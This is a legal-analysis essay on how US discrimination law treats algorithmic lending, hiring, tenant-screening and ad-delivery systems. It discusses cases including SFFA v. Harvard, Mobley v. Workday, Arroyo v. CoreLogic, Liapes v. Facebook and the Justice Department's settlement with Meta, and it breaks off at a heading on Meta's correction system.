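In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It reasoned that admissions are "zero-sum", so an advantage for some applicants because of race is a disadvantage for others. The ruling rests on the Constitution and Title VI and does not directly govern a private lender, but it makes separate cut-offs harder to defend and may encourage challenges to milder corrections.

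But the universities had considered the race of individual applicants, whereas a model chosen from a search applies one formula to everybody, without race as an input. A closer comparison may be *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, in which officials had adopted race-neutral admissions criteria for a selective high school, partly to increase diversity. The Fourth Circuit upheld the policy a month before the Harvard decision. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting, so the question remains open outside the Fourth Circuit.

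Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) distinguished between using race to predict something about a person and using it to decide which other information to rely on. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) treated race-aware training as a form of affirmative action and concluded that existing law left room for it. Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) objected to starting from affirmative action, arguing that many repairs remove unfairness without giving anyone a preference and so need no special justification.

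The Harvard decision weakens Bent's argument most, because he relied on legal scope for affirmative action that the decision narrowed. Kim's argument holds up better, at least for a repair that stops postcode from acting as a proxy for race. Members of group A who lived in postcode 2 lose their low score, but they had it only because of who their neighbours were. Her argument is harder to apply when a developer keeps adjusting a model until approval rates match, because the developer is then aiming for a particular result for each group.

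*The Fair Lending Model* agrees with Kim and considers the industry's caution partly misplaced. Federal officials once took a similar view. In a 2022 settlement, the Justice Department had Meta build a system to reduce disparities in who sees housing advertisements.

The table applies the repairs to the postcode and debt models. The last column is a judgement about US law rather than a summary of rulings, because none of the cases discussed here concerned a repaired algorithm.

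| Repair | Where group data enters | Postcode model | Debt model | Risk of a disparate-treatment claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the input | Decision to drop it | Everyone at 15% | Everyone at 15% | Low before launch |
| Search among models | Choice of finished model | Little change, with only one input | Little change, with only one input | Fairly low before launch |
| Train with group, then average it | Estimation of weights | Everyone at 15% | Still 18% and 12% | Unsettled |
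| Reweigh the records | Estimation of weights | Everyone at 15% | About 17% and 13% | Unsettled, probably higher |
| Separate cut-offs | Each applicant's decision | Group can decide the result | Group can decide the result | Very high |

### The lenders' suit against New Jersey

The Mortgage Bankers Association argues that liability for effects pushes lenders towards the bottom of this table. It sued New Jersey officials on 3 September 2026 over the state's disparate-impact rule, which it claims violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and conflicts with federal law. Its lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative public-interest law firm, describe a "double-bind" in which a lender is safe only if its policies produce demographically balanced outcomes.

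*Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that, according to the suit, a person challenging a lender can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't have to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the business must also prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whereas under the federal three-step test the plaintiff must prove that one did. The association also objects that the rule allows an interest in "achieving diversity" to justify a challenged practice.

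If the association describes these provisions correctly, they give lenders more reason to eliminate gaps, because a lender could lose a case over a trivial gap and not only over a large and unjustified one. Proving that no alternative exists is also difficult, though a stopping rule like the one Hays and colleagues developed would help. A lender could use it to show that retraining the same kind of model was unlikely to achieve much more, but not that different inputs or a different training target would also fail.

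A lender can drop an unjustified input or choose a different model without considering any applicant's race, so the claim that only race-conscious decisions are safe is less convincing. The Pacific Legal Foundation itself emphasises that *Inclusive Communities* requires race-neutral remedies in housing cases, which implies that such remedies exist. The Court also wrote there that "mere awareness of race" does not doom an effort to solve housing problems. To win on its broadest argument, the association would have to show that examining a policy's effects by race is itself suspect, or that the rule leaves lenders no practical neutral option.

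### The claim that corrected models give false results

President Trump raised a different objection in an executive order on state AI laws, signed on 11 December 2025. He wrote that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. In the order, published in the Federal Register (2025), he told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and the FTC to explain when federal law against deceptive practices overrides such laws. Colorado's attorney general said the state would challenge the order in court, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025).

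In *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen replied that models have no inherently truthful output, since developers shape that output through their choices of data and further training. It added that most state laws on algorithmic discrimination require companies to test systems and document the results, but do not require any particular output.

The first reply goes a little too far for a credit model, because its forecasts can be checked against what borrowers do. In postcode 1, 18% of borrowers defaulted. If the repaired model forecasts 15% for that postcode, its forecast is less accurate than the original 18%. But 18% was also wrong for every individual there, because members of A had a 10% risk and members of B a 20% risk. A model could predict those risks only by using group membership, which federal credit law forbids when the trait is race.

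A lender can also keep its most accurate forecast for estimating losses and use a different score to decide who gets a loan. Approving or refusing a loan is a decision, not a claim that can be true or false. In other cases the correction makes a model more accurate about what matters. In the health-care program, for example, replacing cost with a better measure of illness would have shown more accurately who was sick.

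Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case later that month. The department repeated the point about false results, but its main argument was constitutional. Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* quotes the government as saying that a duty to prevent disparate outcomes effectively requires developers to "expressly use demographic characteristics" when they build a model. The government added that in hiring and admissions, recalibrating a model in one group's favour necessarily disadvantages another, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law*.

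The first point is largely true of testing, which requires demographic data, but that doesn't mean the finished model must treat anyone differently by race. Colorado replaced the law in May and removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law* noted that this might make some or all of the claims moot, in which case the courts would not have to answer the question.

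### The incentive not to test

If a company is liable only for intentional discrimination, it is fairly safe from liability when it leaves its model untested. Testing costs money and may reveal a disparity. The company must then either keep the model, with a record showing that it knew about the disparity, or repair it and risk a disparate-treatment claim from people disadvantaged by the change. Under an effects rule, ignorance is no defence, so testing at least gives the company a way to avoid liability.

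The interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* support the first part of this argument. A lawyer at a financial institution said the firm reviewed its models only because of legal risk. An outside specialist had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and thought insurers would not do it unless required to. Another lawyer said testing without a legal mandate could create legal risk.

But the interviews also indicate that regulators' examinations mattered more than the threat of private suits. Firms mostly tested for disparities by race and sex because examiners seemed satisfied with that, even though credit law protects several other traits. Legal liability covered those traits too but led to little testing. A federal agency's decision to stop examining lenders for disparate impact could therefore reduce testing even if courts continued to recognise the claim.

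Effects liability didn't guarantee serious testing either. One firm often skipped tests on models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify those models. Another compared the difference between groups' predicted default rates with the historical difference, and treated a model as low-risk if the predicted difference was no larger. The postcode model approves four times as many people from A, but it would easily pass that test because it understates the difference between the groups' default rates.

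There is less evidence from after the CFPB's change, and it comes mainly from the plaintiffs suing over it. The testing companies BLDS and SolasAI allege that they lost work, and NFHA reports that SolasAI had to delay raising capital. NFHA also cites comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represent lenders and other businesses, as reflecting a fear that the CFPB would treat voluntary efforts to find and fix disparities as disparate treatment. The interviews took place before the rule, and the 35 participants were not a representative sample.

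Comparing how each lender tests its mortgage and car-loan models would be more informative. The Fair Housing Act still supports disparate-impact claims over mortgages, while the new Regulation B rejects them for car loans. If the incentive matters as much as critics fear, lenders should now be cutting tests of their car-loan models faster than tests of their mortgage models.

Lawmakers could also protect companies that test. Regulation B has long kept some voluntary "self-tests" confidential if the lender takes corrective action. But this privilege covers only tests that generate new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, and so excludes analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender would normally find a learned proxy.

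## Vendors and customers: who made the decision

The lender in the loan example bought its model from a vendor. If the model relies on a learned proxy, the lender may not know, and the vendor can say that it never refused anyone a loan. US courts have dealt with this division of labour in cases about a criminal-record filter for landlords, software that grades job applicants, and a score for prospective tenants. The differing outcomes have depended largely on which company set the criteria.

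### A filter that ran on the landlord's settings

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that her son Mikhail, who had a brain injury from an accident, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran his details through CrimSAFE, a screening program from CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The building's staff saw the words "Record(s) Found", without details, and told Arroyo that WinnResidential had turned him down. In December she learned from WinnResidential that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in in June 2017, after Pennsylvania had dropped the charge and a state commission had held a hearing.

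Arroyo settled with WinnResidential and sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act, arguing that refusals based on criminal history disproportionately excluded Hispanic applicants. CoreLogic won on that claim after a ten-day trial, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the result in February 2026.

The trial judge began by asking whether the Act applied to a company like CoreLogic. The appeals court considered this a mistake. The Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable" concerns results, so no kind of defendant is exempt. Courts have accepted that banks, insurers and estate agents can be liable, and a software vendor can be too. But Arroyo had to show that CoreLogic caused the refusal, as part of the first step of the three-step impact test.

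CoreLogic had sorted criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions into categories and offered filters for searching them. The court found that the landlord controlled everything else:

1. how to configure CrimSAFE, including which records mattered and how far back to look
2. which employees could see the full report
3. what message appeared with the report and in any letter of refusal
4. whether a report led to a refusal or to further investigation, and whether to send a letter
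5. whether to approve the application

Yet WinnResidential told the state commission that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings". WinnResidential was partly responsible for this. Every CrimSAFE user could see the full record by default, but WinnResidential's executives hid it from on-site staff because they feared that leasing commissions would influence decisions. The report still included an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant, which on-site staff couldn't do without seeing them.

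### Why supplying the filter did not cause the refusal

The Second Circuit relied on a 2017 Supreme Court decision that limits Fair Housing Act liability to harm at the first step after the defendant's conduct. After CoreLogic supplied CrimSAFE, WinnResidential chose the settings, selected the relevant records and decided on the application, so the refusal came several steps after CoreLogic's conduct.

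Arroyo argued that CoreLogic should be liable if CrimSAFE made housing harder to obtain. The court replied that many things do that, and the Act does not provide a remedy for all of them. She also argued that CoreLogic could have refused to report old records or charges that had not led to a conviction. That would have helped her son, but federal law allows screening companies to report charges less than seven years old. The court declined to hold a vendor liable for supplying lawful information that a landlord might misuse.

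Arroyo's best argument came from employment law. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a biased supervisor made false complaints about an employee, and a vice president believed them and fired him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable even though the vice president had made the final decision. Lawyers call this the cat's-paw theory, after a fable in which a monkey gets a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. Arroyo said WinnResidential had acted on CoreLogic's report in much the same way.

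The court rejected the comparison because CoreLogic had supplied accurate records selected using WinnResidential's own criteria. Even if those criteria had an unlawful effect, they "did not originate with CoreLogic". A vendor whose own model decides which applicants look risky could not say that the criteria originated elsewhere. It might still have a defense, because the theory usually concerns someone who passes on a discriminatory intent, and a learned proxy involves no intent.

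The ruling also allows for a different result on different evidence, because proximate cause is a question of fact. An appeals court overturns a trial judge's finding of fact only for clear error.

### Software as an employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use its recruiting software, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't show how Workday fell under the employment statutes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* She allowed him to try again.

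His second attempt led to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin held in July that Mobley's allegations were enough for him to sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its software.

Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination all define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin interpreted this to cover an outside company to which an employer has delegated a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants. Workday's software allegedly did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She treated screening by a program the same as screening by a person.

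Lin compared the case against Workday with *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association* (1982), in which an outside administrator calculated pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The Second Circuit treated the administrator as the employer's agent. Lin wrote that, on Workday's reasoning, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

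She contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent, because the software plays no part in deciding whom to hire. If iTutorGroup had run its alleged age rule on another company's software, that would have been the same kind of case.

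At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a harder case, in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that use it do not know it does this. The lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know what was happening. Lin concluded that without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employer would lack the intent and the vendor would not count as an employer.

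Workday argued that the Ninth Circuit, in a 1993 case about individual supervisors, had already ruled out separate liability for agents. Lin replied that the case rested on employers' close control over their staff, and that Mobley had not described Workday as under similar control. Other appeals courts have accepted agent liability for outside companies, but the Ninth Circuit has not decided the question.

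Lin rejected Mobley's other argument for liability, that Workday was an employment agency. Agencies find candidates for employers, but Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

### Why the claims of intent failed

Lin accepted that the software could plausibly have inferred Mobley's race and age. Mobley's résumé listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his graduation in 1995. He alleged that hiring algorithms can infer protected traits from such details. That allegation was about proxies, not about whether anyone at Workday wanted the software to reject Black or older applicants.

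Mobley argued that Workday knew about its tools' discriminatory effects, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, as under *Feeney*, awareness is not enough to prove intent. Judge Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but said Mobley could ask to restore them if he found evidence of intent. An email about filtering out certain colleges might be such evidence, though a weight the model learned in training probably would not be.

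A California claim for aiding and abetting discrimination failed for a related reason. Mobley had to name an employer that discriminated against him and show that Workday knew about it, but he complained about Workday's tools and accused no particular employer.

The disparate-impact claim survived on rather thin evidence. A hundred rejections suggest that something in Mobley's applications counted against him, but they can't show whether it was his age, race, health or something unrelated. Lin found that the rejections, together with Mobley's allegations about biased training data and personality tests, were enough at this stage. To win, Mobley will need figures for groups of applicants.

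### Grades and cut-offs in the collective action

In May 2025, Lin allowed other people over 40 to join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The collective covers those who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations".

Workday said that nobody fitted this description because it didn't make recommendations. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and gives the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" grade, she wrote, could count as the denial of a recommendation, even if the software never rejected anyone automatically. She excluded applicants screened only on criteria the employer alone had selected, since Workday would then be no different from the spreadsheet.

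Workday also objected that its customers use the features differently and can switch them off. Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a vendor's model grades 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 who are 40 or older. It rates 300 of the younger group "strong", 300 "good", 250 "fair" and 150 "low". In the older group the numbers are 200, 300, 300 and 200. Four customers then use the same grades in different ways:

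| Customer's policy | Interviews, under 40 | Interviews, 40 and over | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview only "strong" | 300 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Interview "strong" and "good" | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| Interview everyone except "low" | 850 | 800 | 0.94 |
| Ignore the grades | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The vendor could truthfully say that its grades produce no gap until a customer acts on them. The strictest customer could reply that its policy would treat both groups equally if the vendor had graded them equally. In Lin's view, a common policy can have an overall effect even if some employers show none, much as a national company's promotion system can disadvantage women in some regions but not others.

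It is harder to say who made the decision when a tool learns from its customer. Mobley alleges that another feature, Workday Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday says that the feature only connects customers to other companies' AI. If the allegation is right, the vendor's software applied a criterion that came from the employer's past behaviour but that the employer never selected. Lin deferred the question of how far employers' preferences, rather than Workday's algorithms, cause any disparity.

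### Rulings and filings in 2026

Lin ruled on 6 March that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute, contrary to the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits. Workday had argued that *Loper Bright* undermined an earlier California decision in applicants' favour, but Lin found that the earlier decision had not relied on deference to an agency, according to HR Dive (2026). The employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought commentators had exaggerated the ruling, and summed up its practical effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

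The same ruling dismissed, with permission to amend, a disability claim by an applicant who has asthma and has survived cancer. Bussing doubted that screening software could detect either condition. The plaintiffs then alleged that the software could detect indirect signs, such as medical leave or gaps consistent with treatment, and on 22 June Lin let the claim proceed. She found the allegation plausible but has not decided whether Workday's software does this.

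The June ruling also revived claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin rejected this argument, citing a 2023 California Supreme Court decision. A vendor in California is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities, so the plaintiffs don't first have to prove a case against each employer.

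Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes", and that its technology considers only job qualifications. It also asked to appeal the March ruling on age claims immediately. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Lin refused in July because an appeal would not end the case any sooner.

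By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break it up and not to certify separate nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Lin also has doubts about a class. In January she said evidence suggested the applicants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

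Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a hearing on breaking up the collective is due on 9 March 2027. Lin will then apply a stricter standard and look at evidence as well as allegations. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone, or whether Workday was in fact its customers' agent.

### Who holds the evidence

To prove a disparity, the plaintiffs need to compare how the software treated different groups. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on their requests for data. Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* describes her ruling.

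Workday does not have to hand over the data from its own bias tests. Its lawyers chose the data, and the tests were run to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protects them. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that referring to the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues recommend that companies organise their tests this way. The advice is sensible for a client, but a vendor that follows it can know its model's effects while applicants and customers do not.

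Beeler also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' records on applicants. She held that Workday did not control the records in the legal sense because it had no right to obtain them on demand. Workday does store them, and its contracts let it disclose them under a court order. A year earlier, Lin had thought this would probably allow Workday to identify members of the collective. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed other companies, and some had told them to get the data from Workday.

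The plaintiffs did win access to reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so the reports may show what the company knew about possible disparities.

### A score the vendor weighted

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* involved a different product from the company in the Connecticut case, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, which had become SafeRent. The product combined information about an applicant into one score, using weights set by SafeRent's own model.

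Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a federal housing voucher, applied for an apartment in 2021. The management company rejected her because her screening score was too low. She appealed with evidence that she had paid her rent on time for years. The company said it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result.

She and others alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored that a voucher covers much of the rent. They argued that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent answered that landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 a federal judge refused to dismiss the disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department had supported the plaintiffs' view that the Act can cover screening companies.

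The parties settled, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million, including legal fees, and admitted no wrongdoing. For five years, it generally cannot give landlords a score or a recommendation to accept or decline applicants who use vouchers, unless an outside organisation has validated the score for fairness. Landlords can still receive the underlying records. This makes SafeRent's service for these applicants more like CrimSAFE, because the landlord judges the records.

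### Selecting, seeing and overriding

Courts have not adopted a single test for vendors, but the rulings suggest a working one based on who selected the criterion, who could see it, and who could override the result. The table includes both real products and Lin's two hypothetical ones.

| Product | Who selected the criteria | Who could see them | Who could override the result | Position of the vendor |
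|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrimSAFE | Landlord, from the vendor's menu | Landlord | Landlord | Not liable after trial |
| Workday's tools, as alleged | Largely the vendor's models | At most the vendor | Employer, unless rejection was automatic | Suit continues |
| SafeRent score, as alleged | Vendor | Vendor | Landlord in principle, though Louis's said it couldn't | Suit survived, then settled |
| Spreadsheet | Employer | Employer | Employer | Not an agent |
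| Hidden college filter | Vendor | Vendor only | Employer, if it found out | Could be liable as an agent |

The rulings are not directly comparable. The Fair Housing Act applies to any defendant but requires proximate cause. The employment statutes apply only to certain kinds of defendant, so Mobley first had to show that Workday could be an agent. CoreLogic won after a judge had heard the evidence, whereas Workday and SafeRent lost motions in which the court had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

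Customers' power to override screening results helped CoreLogic a great deal but has so far done little for Workday. WinnResidential could have looked into the shoplifting charge and accepted Mikhail anyway. Workday's customers can also ignore its grades, but Lin held that taking part in the decision is enough. If the Second Circuit's first-step rule applied to hiring, Workday could argue that a recruiter's choice always comes between a grade and a rejection.

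The best reason to treat the products differently is where the criteria came from. A landlord that overrides CrimSAFE is making an exception to its own policy, and it knows what the policy is. A recruiter who sees "low" next to a name has to disagree with a judgement whose basis the recruiter may not know. That kind of override exists on paper, but a busy recruiter has little reason to use it. (In data-protection law, the EU's highest court has treated a credit score as itself a decision when lenders draw strongly on it.)

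Even so, a vendor can influence a filter that the customer configures. CoreLogic decided which categories to offer and how far back a search could go. If nearly every landlord kept a vendor's default settings, it would be harder to say that the landlords had chosen them. The Second Circuit did not have to consider this, since it found that WinnResidential's configuration was the only reason CrimSAFE flagged Mikhail's record.

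### Where each party can point to the other

Arroyo ran into the problem before any court defined it. WinnResidential wrote in its refusal letter, which never reached her, that CoreLogic had not made the decision. The on-site manager gave her CoreLogic's phone number. CoreLogic would not release her son's file because her copy of the document proving her authority over his affairs lacked a visible seal. Arroyo took eight months to find out about one shoplifting charge, but the appeals court found nothing unlawful in CoreLogic's conduct.

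If a vendor's model has learned a proxy, no one may be liable for intentional discrimination, because the vendor didn't intend the proxy and the employer doesn't know about it. Agent liability would apply to the vendor in Lin's hypothetical, because that vendor knew what it was selling, but it doesn't establish intent when neither the vendor nor the employer had any.

Disparate-impact law leaves less room for this, because an employer must defend the effects of a selection method even if someone else designed it. In *Griggs*, Duke Power lost over an intelligence test it had not written. Connecticut has gone further with a law in force since October 2026, which Mills describes as barring employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. An applicant there still has to show that there was discrimination.

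That can be very difficult with one employer's data. Suppose the customer in the invented example that interviews only applicants graded "strong" has 50 applicants under 40 and 50 who are older. It would typically interview 15 of the younger group and 10 of the older one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same interview rates, chance would do so less than one time in a million. Each of the vendor's customers may have too few applicants to reveal a pattern that is obvious in their combined data.

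If Lin breaks up the collective after the March hearing, its 15,000 members will have to pursue their age claims separately. Each will then need data from many employers to show what the software did, and some companies already asked for data have referred the plaintiffs back to Workday.

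## Advertising platforms: targeting menus and learned delivery

An ad on Facebook reaches people in two stages. In the first, called targeting, the advertiser picks an audience from the platform's menus, such as women aged 25 to 40 in Ohio. In the second, called delivery, Meta, Facebook's owner, decides which members of that audience see the ad, using models that predict who will respond. A menu choice works as a hard-coded rule that excludes everyone outside the selected group. The delivery models learn from past behaviour whom to favour, and the advertiser may not know that they favour anyone.

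Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives website owners in the United States an extra defence against claims over targeting or delivery. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Platforms have argued that advertisers write the ads and choose the audiences, while the platform only supplies neutral tools.

### Required questions and an open text box

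The leading decision on menus is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. Before they could search or post, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and their preferences for a roommate on the same three points. The site used the answers to build profiles and to filter search results and email alerts. It also had an open box for additional comments, where some users wrote that they wanted a white roommate.

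The court held that Section 230 did not protect the required questions or the filtering based on them, because the site had written the questions and the possible answers and had made answering a condition of using the service. The site kept its immunity for the comments box, even though some comments were more offensive than anything in the menus, because it published them as written and did not prompt users to discriminate. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *9th Circuit Affirms Immunity* (2008) that a site could now lose its protection if it "materially contributes" to allegedly illegal content, but not if it only provides "neutral" tools for communicating.

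Roommates.com lost its immunity but was not held liable. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 2012, the court held that the Fair Housing Act does not cover choosing someone to share one's own home, so the questions had been lawful. The 2008 immunity test still stood and became the main authority against platforms that offer menus of protected traits.

### Age and sex menus for insurance ads

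Facebook's menus were far more detailed. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica placed housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Facebook then removed some of the options. In 2019 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads, but not insurance ads, by age, sex and certain kinds of location.

Samantha Liapes, who was 48, sued Facebook, alleging that it had not shown her life insurance ads because of her age and sex. Claims under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which requires businesses to serve people equally, generally require proof of intentional discrimination. The trial judge found none, reasoning that the tools were neutral even if they could affect some groups more than others, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California Court Rules Meta Advertising Lawsuit Can Continue*. The judge also held that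 Section 230 protected the company.

The state's Court of Appeal reversed both rulings in September 2023 in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc*. Liapes alleged that Facebook required every advertiser to choose the age and sex of its audience and knew that insurers used those choices to exclude women and older people. The judges rejected the argument that the insurers alone were responsible. "Facebook, not the advertisers, classifies users based on their age and gender," they wrote, as quoted in *‘Watershed decision’ says Facebook can be sued for steering ads away* (Egelko, 2023). Such menus sort people by sex explicitly, so Liapes did not need separate evidence of hostility, just as the women in *Manhart* did not. On Section 230, the court compared the menus with the required questions on Roommates.com.

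The law professor Eric Goldman called the conclusion shocking in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023). He objected that the court had treated publishing ads like a retail sale and had ignored that insurers routinely price life insurance by age and sex. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because an insurer that may charge a 60-year-old more has a reason to quote her a higher price but no obvious reason to keep her from asking for a quote. The first has more force, because the ruling could apply to any advertising network that offers age and sex as targeting options, whatever the product.

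The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook*, by Liapes's lawyers at Outten & Golden. The decision let the case continue but did not establish that her allegations were true.

### Identical targeting, different audiences

Removing a trait from the menu leaves delivery untouched. Whenever Facebook can show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

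total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a given user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose a timber company bids $1 per click for a job ad, and the model predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women would click. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 2 cents in an auction to reach a man and 1 cent in an auction to reach a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth 1.5 cents, the job ad wins every auction to reach a man and loses every auction to reach a woman, so a twofold difference in predicted click rates results in no women seeing the ad.

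*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) was the first study to show such effects on a real platform. The researchers bought hundreds of ads for a little over $8,500 and ran them in sets with the same audience, budget and timing, so that only the content differed. Facebook reported the sex of the people who saw an ad but not their race. To estimate race, the researchers uploaded lists from North Carolina's voter records, which include it, and arranged them so that a viewer's location indicated whether the viewer was Black or white.

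The job ads covered 11 kinds of job, with five images for each. Ads for timber jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while ads for janitors reached an audience over 65% female and over 75% Black. The most skewed ads for supermarket cashiers reached an 85% female audience. Among the housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to over 72%.

Part of the skew came from prices. When the researchers changed only the daily budget, the ad's audience was over 55% male at a very low budget and under 45% male at a high one. Other advertisers compete harder for women, so a low-budget campaign loses more of the auctions to reach them. This can happen even if the platform doesn't predict who will like the ad.

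To test whether users' clicks caused the rest of the skew, the researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the software still received the image data. In a test on all US users, the invisible "male" images went to an audience that was about 58% male, and the invisible "female" images to one that was 44% male. Since viewers couldn't tell the images apart, Facebook's software had evidently classified them and predicted their appeal in advance.

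These results cover particular ads in 2019, and Ali and colleagues did not claim that every timber-job ad went to men. Their experiments also could not show whether the delivery model took people's sex and race as inputs or learned to use proxies for them. An outsider would see the same skew either way, but which one the model used matters a great deal for a claim of intentional discrimination.

### From HUD's charge to a settlement

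In March 2019, HUD charged Facebook with "encouraging, enabling, and causing" housing discrimination through both its targeting menus and its ad delivery system. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" about delivery. Ali and colleagues published their results within days.

The Justice Department took over the case and filed a complaint on 21 June 2022 that challenged the menus, the delivery algorithms and a tool called Special Ad Audience. An advertiser supplied a list of people, such as existing customers, and Facebook used the tool to find other users who resembled them. Special Ad Audience had replaced an earlier lookalike tool for housing, job and credit ads after the 2019 settlement over targeting, but a later audit found that demographic bias persisted. A model used to find people like a landlord's current tenants can reproduce the tenants' racial makeup without receiving data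 on race.

The department alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The disparate treatment claim also covered the learned system, because the department claimed that Meta fed protected traits into it. Audacy's *Meta changes ad algorithm system as part of DOJ settlement* quotes the allegation that Meta used "troves of user information", including information related to sex and race, to predict which ad was relevant to whom. On this account, someone had chosen to let the model use sex, even though nobody set how much weight it received. If the allegation was right, Meta resembled the pension fund in *Manhart* more than the lender whose model found postcode by itself.

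No court ruled on that claim, because the parties settled and a judge approved the terms within a week. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads, to offer housing advertisers no targeting options that describe or relate to protected traits, and to build a system to correct disparities in delivery. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page on *United States v. Meta*.

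### How the correction system works

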